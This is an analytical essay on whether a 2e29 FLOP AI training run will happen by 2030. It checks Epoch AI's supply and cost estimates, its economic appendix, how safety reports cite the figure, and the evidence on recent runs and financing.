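The largest training run of 2030 will be the smaller of the run that supply allows and the run that some developer wants to pay for, so the expected run can be no larger than the feasible one. The published ranges suggest a chance of a little under 40% that supply will allow a run of 2e29 FLOP. If a developer would take that opportunity two times out of three, the chance of such a run is about 25%. The two-thirds is only an illustration, and the two events are not independent, because investors optimistic enough to pay for the run will probably also have paid for the factories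 and power plants it needs.

### Why the two are easy to confuse

Epoch AI estimated the size of the on-trend run in two ways. Extending Llama's total training compute at 4.1x a year gives 1.8e29 FLOP. The main text starts from 5e25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs at the time, and multiplies by 4 each year, which gives 2.05e29. Both round to the headline figure of 2e29. Neither calculation accounts for limits on power, chip production or training data.

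The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projection depends heavily on the growth rate. Extrapolating the 90% interval for past growth over six years gives a range of 1e29 to 3.6e29 FLOP, and growth of 5x a year would give 5.9e29.

Epoch AI's supply estimates also rely on expectations. For power, it acknowledged using "projections of actual growth to ground estimates of feasible growth", and considered the result arguably conservative. For chips, it drew on companies' forecasts of demand. The 80% share for training also assumes fourfold growth, so the estimated limit already includes part of the trend.

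This makes the ceiling conservative only as long as demand stays strong. The size of run that is feasible in 2030 depends on what investors believe in 2027 and 2028, because TSMC won't build packaging lines for chips that nobody orders, and utilities won't connect campuses that nobody plans. If spending across the industry were weak for several years, a developer that decided in 2029 to attempt a run of 2e29 FLOP would find that the chips had never been made.

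### What the run would cost

Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a three-month run on 30 million H100-equivalents would cost about $200 billion. That many chips would have cost $900 billion in 2024, at the H100 price of $30,000 that Epoch used. But it assumed that chips would become 44% faster each year while their prices rose 10%, so computing speed per dollar would improve by a factor of 1.44/1.10, or 1.31, a year. Over six years that is a fivefold improvement, which lowers the cost to $180 billion. Spreading the same training over six months would need half the chips and cost half as much.

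Data from real sites suggest a higher price. According to Epoch AI, Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle campus has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings. If costs fall by the same factor of 1.31 a year for four more years, 30 million H100-equivalents would cost about $510 billion in 2030.

Epoch AI's figure of $200 billion looks about right for a seven-month run, but it is less than half the cost of a three-month run. Over seven months, the run would need about 13 million H100-equivalents, costing $220 billion on the same assumptions. An estimate based on power is similar. Epoch AI thought a seven-month run would need 6 GW, which would cost $190 billion at New Carlisle's rate of about $32 billion per gigawatt.

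A single training run would use only a small part of the cluster's life, though. If the hardware lasts five years, a three-month run takes up 5% of that time, equivalent to $10 billion of a $200 billion cluster. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. The developer's main risk is failing to find profitable work for the cluster in the other four years and nine months.

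### The economic case and Appendix F

Epoch AI's main argument for such spending is how much money AI could earn. The world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour. AI that earned 1% of that would bring in $600 billion a year, three times the price of the cluster. Standard economic models predict that growth could speed up tenfold or more if AI replaced most or all human labour. Epoch AI thought investors might then move trillions of dollars into data centres and chip factories.

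Appendix F tries to put a number on how much a society would give up to get there sooner. It imagines a representative person who consumes an amount c every year until year T, when automation makes consumption unlimited. The value of that life is

V = −c^(−γ) × (1 − β^(T+1)) / (1 − β)

Here β is the discount applied to each further year, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Unlimited consumption is worth zero on this scale and everything before it is negative, so the person wants to shorten the wait. The person is indifferent between consuming c₁ until year T₁ and c₂ until year T₂ when

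c₁/c₂ = [(1 − β^(T₁+1)) / (1 − β^(T₂+1))]^(1/γ)

Epoch AI sets β at 0.98 and γ at 1 and brings automation forward from 30 years away to 20. The ratio is 0.346/0.465, or 0.74, so the person would give up 26% of consumption in every year of the wait. American consumption is about $18.75 trillion a year, which makes the sacrifice about $4.8 trillion a year. (Epoch AI gives $4.7 trillion.)

The result is sensitive to the inputs. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 2%, the sacrifice falls to 17%, and with γ at 2 it falls to 14%. Ten years is also a large speedup for one investment. But bringing automation forward by just one year, from 30 years to 29, would be worth 2.3% of consumption, or about $440 billion a year, which is still more than the cluster costs.

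The more serious problem is that the calculation estimates what a society would be willing to pay, which differs from what a company would. A developer earns only what its customers pay, and competition passes much of the benefit on to those customers. The calculation also assumes that the money will bring automation closer, but Epoch AI wrote in *AI in 2030* that scaling trends can't predict when AI will be able to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. And the $60 trillion includes wages for physical work, which a language model can't do alone. Epoch AI called its assumptions aggressive and meant the appendix only to show why huge early investments might make sense. The appendix does show that, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular company will put $200 billion into a cluster by 2030.

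A better guide is the evidence Epoch AI expected investors to look for along the way. One of its examples was a model like GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion within a year of its release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in summer 2025, and by February 2026 the company's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). That figure covers all of OpenAI's products and is a yearly rate rather than a year's income, but OpenAI was close to meeting the test about six months after the release.

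### How others have used the figure

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers relied on the estimate to argue that current methods could keep advancing AI until 2030. They call it the most detailed study of the subject so far. After reviewing the four limits, they point out that technical feasibility is no evidence that developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. They expect that spending to depend on whether scaling still produces valuable abilities in the next few models. They conclude that growth at past rates is "plausible", which is weaker than Epoch AI's "likely".

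Shah and colleagues are less careful with the underlying numbers. They write that Epoch AI projected enough capacity for 100 million H100-equivalents, which could support a run of 2e29 FLOP "under appropriate assumptions". In Epoch AI's median projection, that many chips in a single run would perform 9e29 FLOP. To reach only 2e29, a developer would have to stop after 29 days or accept utilisation of about 9% over the usual 130 days. The statement is true, since chips that can do the larger run can also do the smaller one, but it understates their capacity by a factor of about 4.5. The mismatch may come from a second figure of 100 million in Epoch AI's paper, which is the number of chips the whole industry would have to make.

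By contrast, they are too optimistic about power. They conclude that campuses of 1 to 5 GW will probably be available, so power won't hold back growth on the current path. In Epoch AI's estimate, power is the constraint most likely to limit training runs first, and a single campus reaches 2e29 FLOP only with about 5 GW and a run close to the maximum length considered.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has a much wider readership among governments, overstates the chip limit. According to its technical supplement, trends in chip production suggest that by 2030 developers could train systems with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e30 FLOP. This is more than twice Epoch AI's median for chips, which is 9e29 FLOP, or 45,000 times GPT-4. The report's figure is within Epoch AI's 80% interval, but a lognormal curve fitted to that interval implies only about a one-in-four chance that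 chip supply would allow a run that large. The figure may come from rounding 45,000 to the nearest power of ten.

The same claim appeared a year earlier in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which attributed it to "an analysis" of trends. The 2026 edition drops those words, so the number seems to follow directly from the trends. Both editions make the claim conditional on continued investment. The second says it is unknown whether investment will stay at similar levels, and gives this as a major reason for uncertainty about AI's abilities in the coming years.

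The 2026 edition also contains two other multiples that are hard to reconcile. Its key findings refer to forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. A few pages later, it calculates that the current trend of 5x a year would lead to roughly 3,000 times today's compute. The first multiple equals three years of growth at 5x, and the second equals about five. Applied to the largest known run, of about 5e26 FLOP, the first gives 6e28 FLOP, well below Epoch AI's headline figure, and the second gives 1.5e30, well above it.

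### What developers have trained since

The largest known run is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. The table compares the largest published estimates with the on-trend path starting from Llama 3.1 405B.

| Date | Growth of 4.1x a year (FLOP) | Growth of 5x a year (FLOP) | Largest published estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 3.8e25 | 3.8e25 | about 5e25 |
| Early 2025 | 9e25 | 1e26 | 4e26 (Grok 3) |
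| Mid-2025 | 1.6e26 | 1.9e26 | 5e26 (Grok 4) |
| Mid-2026 | 6.4e26 | 9.5e26 | 5e26 (Grok 4) |

In mid-2025, the largest known run used about three times as much compute as the trend implied. No larger run has become known since, and the trend passed that record around May 2026. By November 2026, an on-trend run would have used about 1e27 FLOP.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their leading models, so the record of known runs includes only those that outsiders have managed to estimate. One of the closed models of 2026 may well have passed 5e26 FLOP.

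The available evidence suggests a pause in the growth of OpenAI's training runs. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Another such step would have required about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training, and OpenAI didn't have the chips to spare. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company owned about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed around half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needs chips for experiments and for its users.

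A new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP was not expected until 2027. A model's total training compute could pass 1e27 FLOP sooner, because it also includes reinforcement learning. But if the record reached only 1e27 FLOP in mid-2027, it would have to grow 5.8x a year to reach 2e29 by mid-2030. Growth of 3.3x a year would have been enough starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025.

Developers could already carry out much larger training runs than any they are known to have attempted. At 40% utilisation, New Carlisle's 700,000 H100-equivalents could perform nearly 9e27 FLOP in six months, about 18 times the total used to train Grok 4. The campus reached that size only recently, so its owners have had little time to use it for such a run.

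In 2025, Epoch AI measured the same gap differently, estimating that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it lasts, a tenth of the 26% in the 2024 model. Total capacity was growing 2.3x a year and training compute 4x to 5x, so runs must either get longer or take a larger share each year. If they don't get longer, growth of 4x a year would bring the share to 40% after five years, the top of the range Epoch AI considered possible, and growth of 5x a year would take it past 100%. The trend can last until about 2030 only if developers keep choosing to devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run.

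### Why an actual run may be smaller

The strongest competition for those chips comes from paying customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record investment wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to generate them. A developer that can't meet demand loses revenue every month it uses a cluster for training, and the loss grows with the size of the run.

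Developers can also improve a model more cheaply than by scaling up pre-training. During 2025, reinforcement learning gave them comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. They also spent heavily on experiments to find more efficient methods, and a large run carried out before those experiments are finished may waste compute. Grok 4 is the usual example. According to Transformer, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers blamed xAI's weaker methods.

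OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. You believes that OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Scaling laws forecast technical measures of a model's performance, and customers may not pay ten times more for a model trained with ten times the compute. If several large runs disappointed in this way, investors could cut spending sharply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes scenarios for 2030, drawn up with the OECD, in which lower returns or a drop in investment slow or stop progress, and treats them as no less plausible than continued growth.

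Shorter runs would make 2e29 FLOP more expensive to reach. The 2024 power estimate assumes a run of about seven months, but in 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months. If that lasts, 2e29 FLOP would take 48 million H100-equivalents, and the hardware would cost about $290 billion at Epoch AI's prices or $800 billion at New Carlisle's.

Developers or governments may also stop training for reasons other than cost. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for the trend to break. The effect of a pause depends on whether construction stops too. If training and construction both halted for three months, the largest run at any later date would be about 30% smaller than the trend implies. If only training stopped, new chips would keep arriving, and the first run after the pause could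 be as large as it would have been without one.

### Why spending may keep up

A $200 billion cluster is easier to fund in 2026 than it was in 2024. Epoch AI's best evidence in 2024 was a press report that the Stargate campus might cost $100 billion. By early 2026, OpenAI had announced plans for $500 billion of infrastructure. Axios reported in April that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, though some of that pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. In May, Epoch AI described AI investment as approaching $1 trillion a year. A $200 billion cluster built over two years would take about a tenth of that annual amount.

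The developers' own spending has grown even faster. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028.

Epoch AI describes the natural expectation that growth will slow as AI companies mature, from 3x a year to 2x, then 50% and then 20% to 30%. Applying those rates to OpenAI's compute budget gives $100 billion in 2027, $150 billion in 2028 and almost $190 billion in 2029. Over a five-year life, a $200 billion cluster costs $40 billion a year before interest, electricity and the owner's profit. OpenAI could afford $40 billion a year even with this slower growth, although it would need the rest of the budget for its other work.

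Developers don't have to own the hardware or have the cash in advance. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan:

- Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than 1 GW of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees part of the losses on $30 billion of it.
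- Five projects borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. A company called Fluidstack will rent them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the risk that it stops paying.

Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The guarantee accounts for at most that 2.75-point difference, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term.

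That seems right for deals of this size, but a run of 2e29 FLOP would need a bigger one. The two sets of loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, so 6 GW would require around $270 billion. Broadcom and the investment firms behind the first deal hope to finance more than 20 GW for several developers by 2028. At that scale, the guarantees would strain even Broadcom, and so far lenders have taken little of Anthropic's risk without a guarantee. Lenders also rely on years of lease payments, which come mostly from serving customers. They have been willing to finance a large stock of chips, but they haven't shown that they would welcome a plan to take most of it away from customers for half a year.

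Epoch AI argues that developers will keep expanding training anyway, because a tenfold increase in training compute allows roughly a tenfold cut in the compute needed to serve users at the same quality. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each and get the same output with about a fifth of the total. As inference grows, a better-trained model saves more compute, so training and inference should grow together. The argument works as long as this tradeoff holds, and Epoch AI knew of no sign yet that it was failing. But the argument applies to all of a developer's training, including reinforcement learning and smaller models, and doesn't require a single enormous run.

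The reasons for the 2025 pause may also be temporary. Developers were short of chips, but the sites they ordered then have started to open. Reinforcement learning took little compute because it started at a small scale, but Epoch AI's researchers expected its rapid growth to last little more than another year, after which larger pre-training runs could again be the better use of compute. They expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

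The growth of the largest clusters also suggests that a developer following the trend would own enough hardware for a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030 without any special effort to reach that scale. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain about 2 million chips if the number keeps growing 1.6x a year. That would be between 1% and 27% of the chips made that year. If each chip were nine times as fast as an H100, the supercomputer would have the computing power of 18 million H100s, enough for 2e29 FLOP in a little under six months.

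In 2025, Epoch AI made the forecast it had avoided a year earlier. In *AI in 2030*, it predicted that present trends would most likely continue, with the largest models of 2030 using about 1e29 FLOP on clusters costing around $200 billion. It named investment as a key uncertainty. Spending figures since then support the forecast for clusters better than the forecast for training runs, because they show that companies are buying chips, but not how many they will use to train a single model.
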